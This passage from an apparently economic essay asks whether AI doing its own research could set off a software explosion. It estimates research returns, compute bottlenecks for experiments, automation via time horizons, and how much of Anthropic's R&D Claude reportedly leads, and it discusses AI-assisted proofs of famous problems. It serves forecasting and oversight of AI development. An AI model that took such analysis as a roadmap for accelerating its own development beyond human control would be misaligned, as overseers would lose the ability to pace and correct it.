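The essay attributes the slowdown in growth to markets. It cites research showing that less productive American companies have gained market share from more productive ones, and that companies trailing their industry's leaders have become less likely to catch up. A good idea contributes less to the economy if the company that has it can't expand.

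Computer chips are the best counterexample to the weak-competition explanation. Manufacturers needed ever more researchers to keep improving chip density at the same rate. Weak competition elsewhere in the economy can't easily explain that, because chip density directly measures technical progress and manufacturers sold what they developed.

Patent counts also don't measure how much each invention improves productivity. Suppose research spending and patents both grow tenfold while productivity grows no faster. Each patent then contributes a tenth as much to growth as before. That could be because markets waste good inventions or because each invention is a smaller step, and patent counts can't show which. Even the breakthrough measure only tracks an invention's influence on later patents, which may have little to do with its economic value. Fort and colleagues themselves find that the stock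 market values the average patent less than it used to. The essay takes this as a sign that markets work poorly, but smaller ideas could also explain it.

Some direct estimates support the essay. Almeida and colleagues cite work by Klüppel and Knott (2023) that implies a β between about −0.02 and −0.24, which would mean knowledge makes further progress slightly easier. Klüppel and Knott still find that research productivity has fallen, but suspect the reasons are that companies have become worse at managing research and that too much money goes to research relative to development.

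If markets or management are the problem, a β of 3.1 overstates how much harder ideas have become. But AI might still not raise growth quickly. It could produce many good inventions that companies are slow to use, and productivity would then rise much less than the research behind it.

### Research spread over more products

Another group of theories, called second-wave endogenous growth theories, is consistent with the evidence from individual technologies but implies that growth need not slow without more researchers. Like semi-endogenous theory, these theories try to explain why a much larger research force hasn't produced faster growth. Their explanation is that the extra researchers work on a larger number of products.

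In a simple version, each product improves at the rate

g = δ(R/V)^λ

where V is the number of products. If the population doubles and companies respond by developing twice as many products, each product gets the same research effort as before and improves at the same rate. Buyers benefit from more choice, but growth doesn't rise permanently. Growth also doesn't die out when the population stops growing, because β is effectively zero.

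Almeida and colleagues cite a study by Ang and Madsen that supports this view. The study covers 26 countries from 1870 to 2010 and implies a β of about 0.02, with growing product variety absorbing the extra research effort.

The falling productivity of chip and crop research doesn't refute these theories. Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2026) propose a model in which companies gradually run out of ways to improve a technology and go out of business, while new companies introduce technologies with more room for improvement. Each technology gets harder to improve, but the economy can still grow at a constant rate. Researchers who followed one technology for decades would see it get harder to improve, but would miss the new technologies that are easier to improve.

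In semi-endogenous theory, a shortage of researchers is the main limit on technological progress, so automating research can speed it up enormously. In second-wave theory, human researchers have mostly developed additional products, and if AI researchers do the same, the gain is much smaller. But Philip Trammell, in *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, shows that the size of the gain depends on why research on each product isn't already faster.

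Adding researchers to the same product may quickly stop helping. Perhaps no team, however large or brilliant, could double the efficiency of an assembly line in five minutes. Trammell describes an early model in which progress on a product rises only with the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of researchers. If this were literally true, going from a million researchers to a billion would speed up progress by about 15%. The idea production function with λ = 1 would give a thousandfold increase.

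Full automation could still make growth accelerate, because robots could build more robots and get better at it. Suppose the number of robots grows by 10% a year at first, and that this growth rate rises by 3% a year as they become more efficient. The growth rate would then take more than 23 years to reach 20%. Growth would keep speeding up, but it would never become infinite at a finite date, which can happen in semi-endogenous models.

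The other possibility is that companies have wasted most of their research on slightly different versions of the same things, because each needs its own patent or trade secret to make a profit. In that case, AI researchers that coordinated on fewer products could speed up growth dramatically, even if they were no smarter or more numerous than human researchers were generations ago. Trammell considers this much less plausible.

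He also finds that almost all second-wave models have the strange implication that a country could produce unlimited output in almost no time if it quickly cut its range of products and concentrated its research on the rest. Any country, or even a large company, could have tried a milder version of this long ago. *The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* (2026) estimates that, under standard assumptions, permanently returning to the product variety of the early modern period would be worth as much as making people about a hundred times richer.

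The world is unlikely to have overlooked such an opportunity, so product variety probably isn't the main reason growth hasn't accelerated. Trammell's best guess is that rising difficulty explains most, but not all, of the fall in research productivity. Second-wave theorists can avoid the problem by assuming that extra research on each product brings very little, but the 2026 paper calls this empirically questionable. The prediction that automating research would raise growth only slowly depends on the same assumption.

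## Whether the returns to AI research are high enough

The value of r for the whole American economy, about a third, is a poor guide to r for AI software, which has improved far faster. Published estimates for software run from about 0.8 to 4, and most of their error ranges include 1, the break-even point for fully automated research on a fixed stock of chips.

### Dividing one growth rate by another

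Researchers usually estimate r for software as they do for the economy, by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Growth rates here are in log points, the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. Doubling every year is 0.69 log points, and tripling is 1.10.

The method follows from the idea production function, g = δ R^λ A^(−β). Taking logarithms and differentiating gives the speed at which the growth rate itself changes:

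d ln g/dt = λ g_R − β g

where g_R is the growth rate of research effort. When efficiency improves at a steady rate, the left-hand side is zero, and g/g_R equals λ/β, which is r.

Dividing efficiency growth by the growth of research effort gives a misleading estimate of r when growth isn't steady. Suppose the true r is one, with λ and β both at one, and laboratories suddenly start expanding their research effort by 0.86 log points a year instead of 0.2. After three years, efficiency growth has risen from 0.2 to only about 0.69, and dividing that by 0.86 gives an r of 0.8. This may be happening now, since the leading AI laboratories have expanded their staff very quickly since late 2022. Cunningham and colleagues think steady growth is a reasonable assumption for the past, but they don't expect it to hold if AI starts to accelerate its own development.

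### Estimates from chess programs to language models

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the newest estimate and collects earlier ones, including Erdil and colleagues' for chess, Ho and Whitfill's for language models and computer vision, and the starting value in Davidson and Houlden's simulation of a software explosion. Eth and Davidson (2025) compared the growth in research input in several fields of software with how quickly efficiency doubled. Like Erdil and colleagues, they found that software gets harder to improve, but their range for r starts at one, so progress would at least keep its pace if AI did all its own research.

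| Source | Data | Method | r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues (2024) | Stockfish chess program, 2013–2024 (historical) | Statistical model of a detailed record | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson (2025) | Several fields of software (historical) | Ratio of growth rates | none given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden (2025) | Computer vision (historical) | Judgement based on past growth | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
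| Ho and Whitfill (2025) | Language models (historical) | Average growth rates and counts of papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill (2025) | Computer vision (historical) | Average growth rates and counts of papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Tadepalli (2026) | AI models from 2012 to 2025, laboratory staff since 2022 | Ratio of growth rates | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Chess has the best data because Stockfish's developers estimate how much playing strength each update adds. Erdil and colleagues converted these gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect. They measured research effort by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes. Their statistical model allows for random ups and downs and for sudden jumps, such as the one in 2020 when Stockfish adopted neural networks. They estimated r at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could easily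 be one.

Other fields have no such record. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* describes the same team's estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software. Each estimate relies on a single average rate of progress and a count of the people publishing relevant papers. All four central estimates are above one, but none by a statistically significant margin. Epoch AI gives more weight to the chess result.

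Another problem with the vision and reinforcement learning figures is that they measure how much computation or practice a system needs to learn, while the feedback loop depends on how much research a trained system can do on a given chip.

Tadepalli therefore gives half the weight to running costs. The computation that AI models need to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions has fallen by about 1.17 log points a year. Three estimates of training efficiency share the other half:

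- 0.99 for the first stage of training language models;
- 0.92 for image recognition;
- 0.09 for the improvements to language models that help equally at any scale.

The weighted average is 0.92, so software becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year. Staff at the leading laboratories grows by about 0.86 log points, or 2.4 times. Dividing the two gives

r = 0.92/0.86 = 1.07

The two growth rates cover different years. The staff figure begins in late 2022, the data on running costs begin in April 2024, and the training estimates go back to 2012. When Tadepalli varies both rates within plausible ranges, r is above one in 56% of the simulations. This share depends on the ranges chosen, so it isn't a forecast.

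With an r of 1.07, growth would accelerate very slowly. If λ = 1 and efficiency starts from its recent pace, the growth rate would take about eight years to double. With Ho and Whitfill's 1.89, it would double in about fourteen months. For the next few years, whether r is close to one or close to two therefore matters more than whether it is slightly above or slightly below one.

### What counts as research effort

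Counting only staff leaves out the chips that researchers use for experiments. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and experiments took the rest. The world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year, or 1.19 log points. If research effort grew as fast as the chip stock, r would be

r = 0.92/1.19 = 0.77

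At that value, the growth rate of software efficiency would halve in under four years once AI did all the research on a fixed stock of chips.

One can also measure research effort by combining both inputs, each weighted by its share of research spending. A laboratory that spends efficiently gets the same gain from the last dollar spent on each input, so the shares indicate how much research depends on each. Tadepalli considers a weight of about two thirds for experimental computing and one third for staff. Computing grows by 1.3 log points a year and staff by 0.85, so research effort grows by about 1.15, and r is 0.80.

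Leaving out experiments makes r look too high because it attributes progress to researchers alone when some of it came from their chips. A team with three times as many chips as the year before can test more ideas, even if its members are no better at coming up with them. Epoch AI points out that hardware and software have historically improved at similarly rapid rates. One possible reason is that faster chips let researchers explore more complex algorithms. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most computation to find and validate.

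The bias matters more for forecasts than the drop from 1.07 to 0.80 suggests. Staff and chips grew together in the past, but in a software explosion, as in Forethought's simulation, AI labour multiplies while computing power for experiments stays fixed. If labour accounts for a third of research effort and experiments for two thirds, doubling labour alone raises research effort by only 26%. Progress then accelerates only if r is above three, which is higher than any central estimate in the table. This calculation assumes an elasticity of substitution of one. With a lower elasticity, the shortage of experiments would eventually slow research more.

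Better software might also let laboratories run more experiments on the same chips. If each doubling of software efficiency doubled the number of useful experiments a laboratory could run, both inputs would double and the threshold would return to one. Epoch AI warns that software progress may not greatly reduce the compute that experiments need. Small experiments may well need less, but a laboratory that has to test an idea at the full scale of its largest models will still use most of its chips to do so.

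Counting research effort only at the leading laboratories can also make r look too low, because their researchers use ideas from universities and other companies, where effort has grown more slowly. Research and engineering staff across the whole AI sector grows by about 23% a year, or 0.21 log points. With that figure in the denominator, r would be above four. This measure is surely too broad, since most of these people do nothing to improve the leading models, but it shows how much the estimate depends on whose work is counted. Erdil and colleagues note that in a new field, narrow measures of effort can grow much faster than broad ones because they start from a lower base.

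Better statistics can't easily settle which measure of research effort is right. Erdil and colleagues propose a basic test of whether a measure predicts progress better than assuming that effort makes no difference. They often find that no available measure passes.

### What counts as progress

Estimates of how fast AI software improves differ even more. Cunningham and colleagues list several, which imply very different values of r if research effort triples every year.

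| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | r |
|---|---|---|
| First stage of training, small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 |
| First stage of training, largest models | 2.5 times | 0.8 |
| First stage of training, models up to 2023 | 3 times | 1.0 |
| All software improvements | 3.5 times | 1.1 |
| All software improvements, higher estimate | 10 times | 2.1 |

The tenfold estimate comes from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). Estimates for the first stage of training leave out everything companies do to a model afterwards, which has become a large part of their work. On the other hand, some of the apparent improvement in software may come from better data that companies bought. Cunningham and colleagues found hardly any figures on laboratories' spending on data, so nobody can reliably separate the effect of better software from that of better data.

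The gap between small and large models also matters, because some improvements only pay off in large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues, whose work both Tadepalli and Cunningham and colleagues use, retrained older kinds of language model with and without particular innovations. Their work accounts for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on the size of the training run contributed a factor of about 2,700. The remaining factor of 2.6 over eleven years is the source of the 0.09 in Tadepalli's average. Using 0.09 alone would put r at about 0.1.

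Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case, in which AI capabilities C depend on algorithms A and training compute T as

C = min(A, T) × T

Better algorithms raise capabilities only while A is below T. Once A reaches T, AI researchers could keep inventing better algorithms, but none would raise capabilities until the company had more chips, so a software explosion on a fixed stock of chips would stop at that point.

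The historical pattern may partly reflect what companies were looking for. They expected their training runs to keep growing, so they had little reason to look for algorithms other than those that work best in large runs. With a fixed stock of chips, they would try to make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. A value of 0.1 is therefore probably too pessimistic, but the larger estimates may include gains that would not be possible with a fixed stock of chips.

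### How much a better model has to help

Because people still do much of the research, Cunningham and colleagues express their threshold as a 15% rise in research productivity for each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. One point separates Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 from its successor, Claude Opus 4.8.

The threshold comes from following one improvement around the loop. Past models gained about 6.5 points on the index for each log point of training compute, or 4.5 points for each doubling. Cunningham and colleagues assume that more efficient algorithms help as much as an equal increase in compute. An extra point therefore takes 1/6.5, or about 0.15, log points of additional software efficiency. They set r at one, because they take both software efficiency and research effort to have tripled each year. The loop then sustains an acceleration only if the extra point raises research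 effort by more than 0.15 log points, or roughly 15%:

r × (gain in research effort per point) × 6.5 > 1

The 9% estimate of the actual gain (ln 4/16 = 0.087) assumes that AI gave engineers no clear boost in February 2025. To reach the threshold over the same 16 points, productivity would have had to rise nearly twelvefold, rather than the fourfold that Anthropic's engineers reported. Even a loop of this strength would eventually more than double an initial gain in efficiency, since each 1% would lead to a further 0.56%, then another 0.32%, and so on.

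Technical workers in a METR survey reported a smaller gain, of 1.4 to 2 times their productivity without AI, which over 16 points would be 2 to 4% per point. Research effort also depends on more than engineers' productivity. If staff account for a third of research spending, making them four times as productive raises research effort about 1.6-fold, or 3% per point.

But the gain per point is probably rising. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, because neither of the earlier models was much use for research. When Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers, a model it tested in April 2026 made the better decision 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

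The threshold also depends on r. Each point has to raise research effort by about 20% if r is 0.77, but only by about 8% if r is 1.89, which is less than the 9% estimate. The conclusion that AI research was still below the threshold in mid-2026 holds only if r is less than about 1.8.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest another way to estimate the gain, which doesn't rely on engineers' self-reports. Studies of the trade-off between better models and more computing at the time of use imply that an extra point is worth about as much as running 15 to 30% more copies of the AI. The effect on research then depends on the share of its budget a laboratory spends on running AI researchers. At the high end of the range, this share would have to be about half to reach the 15% threshold. At the low end, even the whole budget would not quite be enough. No laboratory publishes the share, but Cunningham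 and colleagues think it is probably still small compared with the shares spent on staff and experiments. This supports their view that the loop was not yet self-sustaining, although the studies behind the 15 to 30% are several years old.

### Data and experiments that could settle the matter

The most useful thing to learn is how fast AI software is becoming more efficient. Tadepalli calculates that knowing this rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether a software explosion occurs in his model, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove only 24%. An explosion never occurs when the rate is in the slowest fifth of his range, and occurs in 85% of simulations when it is in the fastest fifth. In the model, an explosion also requires AI to take over new research tasks quickly enough.

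AI companies already have much of the missing information. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how much computing power they used to train each model since 2024, so that economists could separate the effect of better software from that of larger training runs. They also want figures over time for spending on staff, on experiments and on running AI for research. A breakdown of staff by seniority and role would help, because total headcount includes many people who do no research. With these figures, economists could calculate the growth of research effort directly instead of choosing between staff and chips as a measure of it.

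Past data can't easily show how well AI labour makes up for a shortage of experiments, because staff and computing have grown together. A laboratory could find out by randomly assigning teams different numbers of researchers and amounts of computing, then comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this would be expensive. Varying the amount of AI labour instead of the number of people would be cheaper.

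The easiest test is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If they expected little from either alone but a great deal from both, that would suggest that more AI labour would do little without more chips. Managers could be wrong, but they choose between researchers and computing power every time they set a budget.

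A laboratory could also run a randomised trial, giving some researchers the newest model and others a slightly older one, and measure how much more research the first group completes. That would test the 15% threshold directly, as long as the laboratory measured finished research and not just lines of code. Repeating the trial with each new model would show how quickly the gain per point is rising.

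## Whether research can be automated fast enough

Even if the return to research is above one, the feedback loop stalls unless AI takes over the remaining human tasks quickly enough. Tadepalli models how quickly this must happen in a laboratory with a fixed number of chips and human researchers, and uses recent data to estimate whether automation is fast enough.

### Two conditions for acceleration

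Tadepalli divides AI research into many tasks, as Benjamin Jones does, and describes AI progress with two quantities. Capability, α, is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much research a given amount of computing power produces on those tasks. Doing a task better also counts as efficiency, because he assumes that quality and cost are interchangeable within a task. A model that writes better code for the same money is therefore more efficient, but it becomes more capable only when it can do a task that AI could not do before.

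Let L be the number of human researchers and X the number of researchers whose work the AI systems can supply. Research effort can't exceed either of these limits:

R ≤ L + X

R ≤ L (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

L + X is the whole workforce, human and AI. The other limit is the weak-link ceiling, which applies no matter how many AI researchers the chips can run.

If efficiency improves but capability doesn't, research effort rises towards this ceiling and stops there. Ideas keep getting harder to find, so growth falls.

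Greater capability alone fails to sustain growth for a different reason. Suppose a laboratory has 100 people and enough chips to run 1,000 AI researchers. If AI learns to do every task, all 1,100 researchers can work on anything, but there are still only 1,100 of them. With research effort fixed at that level, growth slows as ideas get harder to find. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth because they increase the number of AI researchers that a fixed stock of chips can run.

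An acceleration therefore needs both limits to rise fast enough. Tadepalli treats the growth in laboratory staff, 0.86 log points a year, as the growth in research effort behind recent progress. If hiring stopped, the AI workforce would have to grow at least as fast to take its place, and so would the weak-link ceiling. The AI workforce grows fast enough if r, which Tadepalli puts at 1.07, exceeds one. The ceiling rises fast enough if the capability return, r_C, also exceeds one:

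r_C = g_H/((1 − σ) g_R)

Here g_R is the growth rate of research effort, and g_H is the rate at which the share of work left to people shrinks. The smaller of r and r_C determines how strongly progress eventually accelerates.

### From time horizons to automation

Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates g_H from METR's time horizon. An AI system's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon of the best models has doubled every 131 days since 2023.

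He assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. To estimate how research hours divide between short and long tasks, he uses 96 software and research tasks from METR's collection that skilled people have completed while being timed. An eight-hour task counts eight times as much as a one-hour task. On this weighting, tasks longer than four hours make up 74% of the work, and those longer than eight hours make up 37%. Raising the horizon from four hours to eight would thus automate half of the remaining human work.

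Fitting a smooth curve to all the tasks above four hours gives a slightly higher figure. On this curve, the share of work left to people is proportional to h^(−k), where h is the horizon and k is 1.31. Each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work (1 − 2^(−1.31)). If people did half the work today, they would do 20% after one doubling, 8% after two and 3% after three.

Some of the growth in horizons comes from larger training runs, which would stop growing if the stock of chips were fixed. Tadepalli attributes 46% of it to better software. On software progress alone, the horizon would double about every 285 days, and the work left to people would shrink by 69% a year. With σ at 0.61, the value he takes from an earlier model of AI automation, the capability return is

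r_C = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93)/(0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

where 1.93 is the yearly growth of the horizon in log points. Capability progress could slow by about two thirds before it became the tighter limit.

The 60% is the weakest part of this estimate. Only 15 of the 96 tasks take more than four hours, and none takes more than 18.5 hours. If Tadepalli includes all tasks above one hour, k falls to 0.52 and each doubling automates only 30% of the remaining work. Data from jobs that open-source programmers did on their own projects give 73%, but METR had asked those programmers for jobs of at most two hours, so long tasks are scarce in that sample.

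Existing measurements also barely cover what AI can now do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, at the upper end of what METR could measure. Any forecast of further automation depends on tasks longer than almost all the tasks people have timed.

METR's tasks are tidier than real research, with clear goals and automatic scoring. If messy work cuts the time horizon to a tenth but the horizon still doubles every 131 days, automation happens later but at the same rate. It would be a more serious problem if task length were a poor measure of difficulty. An experienced researcher may need only an hour to decide which idea deserves a large training run, yet that decision might be harder for AI than a week of programming. If so, a longer time horizon would not mean that AI could make it.

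### How fast is fast enough

Davidson and colleagues find that weak links don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over further tasks quickly enough. For AI software, Tadepalli's capability condition implies a rough minimum speed, with the share of work left to people shrinking by at least (1 − σ) × 0.86 log points a year.

| σ | Yearly fall needed in the share of work left to people |
|---|---|
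| 0 | 58% |
| 0.3 | 45% |
| 0.5 | 35% |
| 0.61 | 28% |

The main estimate, a fall of 69% a year, is fast enough in every row. With k at 0.52, the fall is 37% a year, which is too slow if σ is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti assume for the whole economy. Even in the easiest case, AI research has to be automated more than fifteen times as fast as American business, where machines took over 1.7% of the remaining human tasks a year.

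To account for this uncertainty, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from ranges that cover the published evidence. Capability and efficiency both improve fast enough in 49% of them, only capability does in 37%, only efficiency in 7%, and neither in 7%. Efficiency is the tighter limit in 80% of the simulations.

The 49% is the share of simulations that produce a software explosion given the ranges Tadepalli chose, not the probability that one will happen. Other reasonable choices change it a lot. For example, his value for r is 0.80 when experiments count as research effort. If the simulations used the same spread around that value, the efficiency condition alone would hold in about 30% of them instead of 56%.

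The data also come from past AI development, which may not resemble the years ahead. The model always leaves some tasks to people, so it can't represent full automation. It treats better-than-human judgement about research as another gain in efficiency, although some forecasters expect such judgement to drive an explosion. These omissions may make the result too low, but leaving out the chips needed for experiments probably makes it too high.

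### Whether thinking can replace experiments

More thinking might reduce the number of experiments that AI research needs, since researchers can design each test more carefully and discard weak ideas before testing them. But a laboratory eventually has to try a promising idea at large scale.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, looked for an answer in the choices of four AI companies: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Between 2014 and 2024, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. The more easily computing can replace researchers, the more strongly companies should have responded by using more computing per researcher. The equation is

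ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/p) + constant

where K is computing power used for research, H is staff, w is pay and p is the price of computing. Whitfill and Wu estimate σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. If that is right, extra AI labour can largely make up for a shortage of chips.

This calculation treats a unit of computing power as equally useful in every year. But AI models grew enormously over the period, so an experiment close to the size of the largest model now needs far more computing power. Whitfill and Wu therefore also measure research computing by the number of these frontier-scale experiments it can run. The price of each experiment rose faster than researchers' pay, and the resulting estimate of σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in their theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that a laboratory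 needs researchers and experiments in fixed proportions.

Whether AI software progress can accelerate on a fixed stock of chips depends on which of the two values of σ is correct. If σ is above one, progress can accelerate whenever λ is larger than β, which is the usual condition that r exceeds one. If σ is below one, the shortage of experiments eventually caps research effort, and growth keeps accelerating only if β is negative. A negative β would mean that ideas were getting easier to find, and a constant number of human researchers could then produce an explosion without any AI. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

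They repeated both estimates with different parts of the data.

| Data | σ for computing power | σ for frontier-scale experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All companies and years | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout. But even the more optimistic approach can imply that experiments eventually hold research back, because 0.89 is below one.

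There is good reason to doubt the figure of 2.58, because adjusting for the size of training runs reverses the conclusion. If computing power were the right measure, the adjustment should leave the estimate unchanged. But the estimate for frontier-scale experiments has worse data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training. This makes the number of frontier-scale experiments the same for all companies and years, although that number is one of the two inputs they want to compare. The assumption also conflicts with the later estimate that OpenAI's experiments took nine times as much computing as its final training runs in 2024. There are only 27 observations in all.

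A year later, Cunningham and colleagues still call these findings inconclusive, partly because it is unclear whether larger training runs require larger experiments. AI might also get better at learning from small tests. If a run at a thousandth of full size reliably predicts the full-scale result, the same chips allow a thousand times as many useful experiments. A single improvement of this kind would raise the limit on experiments without removing it, but AI that kept improving its predictions could keep raising it.

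Informed guesses differ widely on how much faster researchers would have to work to double the overall pace of progress. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, quotes Anthropic's view that AI would have to help its staff roughly ten times as much as it does now. Since staff reported a fourfold gain, this implies that researchers would have to work about 40 times as fast. Redwood Research guesses that five times as fast would be enough. If labour accounts for a third of research effort and experiments for the rest, the answer is eight times.

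### How much of its own research AI already does

Anthropic estimates in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that its AI model, Claude, led about 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026. Leading a task means doing most of it from general instructions while people only supervise. The share was below 1% in February, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

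To reach these figures, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into 378 detailed categories, weighted by staff time. Claude studied how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was, so AI was grading its own contribution. The result also depends on what counts as automated. AI had taken over none of the work under the strictest definition and more than 90% under the loosest.

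These numbers allow a rough check on the time-horizon method. If tasks that Claude leads count as automated, the share left to people fell by about a quarter in six months, from 99% to 74%. At the method's rate of a 60% fall every 131 days, it should have fallen by more than 70%. Using the slower observed rate in Tadepalli's formula, with his other values unchanged, lowers r_C from 3.5 to about 0.8. Two data points aren't conclusive, since a company may take months to hand over work that AI can already do, and automation may speed up after a slow start. But this evidence makes capability's lead look smaller than the time horizons suggest.

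The 26% doesn't measure the speed of research either. Claude might lead a task that takes as long as before, or eliminate most of the time needed for a task that a person still leads.

Code figures have a similar problem. Claude wrote about 80% of Anthropic's new code by mid-2026, and each engineer added roughly eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Redwood Research guessed in 2025 that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of low-value code. People also have to check what AI writes, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that this review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

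More direct evidence comes from METR, which spent about eleven weeks in the autumn of 2026 studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers believed that help from AI explained much of the increase. The effect is substantial, though far smaller than the growth in code. This estimate doesn't show that the acceleration would sustain itself, because Anthropic's stock of chips was not fixed.

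Outsiders can't fully check the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that public knowledge of automated AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

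Companies have begun to publish one measure of progress, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model can compress text after the first stage of training. Lower is better. OpenAI released its figures in November 2026, and *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gave Anthropic's a month later. Unlike the amount of code, loss describes the models that research produces. But it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. It also falls when a company trains a larger model, so loss alone can't show how much of the improvement came from better research.

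## Whether faster AI research speeds up the rest of technology

A model with a lower pretraining loss helps a hospital or a steelworks only if it is also better at the work they need done. AI research could therefore speed up for years while medicine, energy and manufacturing advance at close to their old pace.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI improve its own software, from broad ones, which raise output in the rest of the economy. The feedback loop requires only narrow capabilities. An AI system that gets better at speeding up training code helps build its successor, even if it is no better at running a warehouse.

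Whether broad capabilities accelerate too depends on how much of each software improvement carries over to them. Suppose they rise by e% when software efficiency, A, rises by 1%, so that they grow at e × g. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, g is proportional to A^(λ−β). If e shrinks in proportion to A^(−ρ) as the software improves, broad capabilities accelerate only if

λ − β − ρ > 0

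Suppose λ = 1, β = 0.5 and e starts at one. When software efficiency has risen 100-fold, it is growing ten times as fast as at the start. If ρ is 0.5, e has fallen to a tenth by then, so broad capabilities are growing at their original pace. If ρ is 1, e has fallen to a hundredth and broad capabilities are growing at a tenth of their original pace. They then never exceed about 2.7 times their starting level, even though software efficiency goes to infinity in the equation.

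Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a shortage of data could make e shrink. An AI system can try millions of changes to a program and see at once which ones make it faster, but it can't practise managing a building site that way. They think narrow capabilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term. The acceleration would probably extend to other work that computers can check, such as mathematics and most programming.

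The two kinds of capability may not stay separate. An AI system working only to raise its benchmark scores might discover how to learn from far fewer examples, or how to keep learning while people use it. Either ability would help with almost any job.

### Mathematics, where thinking is nearly the only input

Mathematics needs no laboratory, and a computer can check a proof. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how the prime numbers are distributed (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*).

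The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, writes that this is probably more Lean than people had ever written. The Lean community confirmed the proof within a day, as described in 澎湃科技's *“AI攻克黎曼猜想”获Lean数学社区认证* (2026). Dozens of researchers compiled the code, several independent programs checked the reasoning, and two more tools confirmed that the code proved the standard Riemann hypothesis rather than a subtly different statement.

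OpenAI had already released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September. This is another Millennium Prize Problem, about the equations that describe how fluids flow. On the day of the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result.

These proofs show how much a field can gain from cheap thinking alone, but they are weaker evidence about β. A large jump in research effort would solve many old problems whether β was high or low, and β's effect would appear only later, in how much work the next problems took. Mathematicians also built up the backlog of famous open problems over more than a century, so AI may solve the ones within its reach and then slow down, as in the apple-picking model. No such slowdown had happened by late November, at least with Navier–Stokes, where the second result came about two months after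 the first.

The length of the Riemann proof suggests that the problem was as hard as it looked, and that AI supplied an enormous amount of labour without finding a shortcut. But length is only a rough guide to difficulty, because Lean requires steps that a mathematician would skip and an AI system may write far more than it needs to.

As proofs become easier to produce, people also have more to understand. Alpöge and Claude produced a version of the Riemann proof in ordinary prose but didn't publish it. It is more than 250,000 pages long, and someone reading fifty pages a day would need about 14 years to finish it. *Will AI replace RAs/Professors/Economists?* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) divides knowledge work into producing something, verifying it and judging whether it was what anyone wanted. In mathematics, AI has made production much easier and Lean has done the same for verification, so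 judgement is likely to be the step that limits progress. That may slow mathematicians more than AI, since an AI system can use a verified theorem in its next proof even if nobody has read the theorem's own proof.

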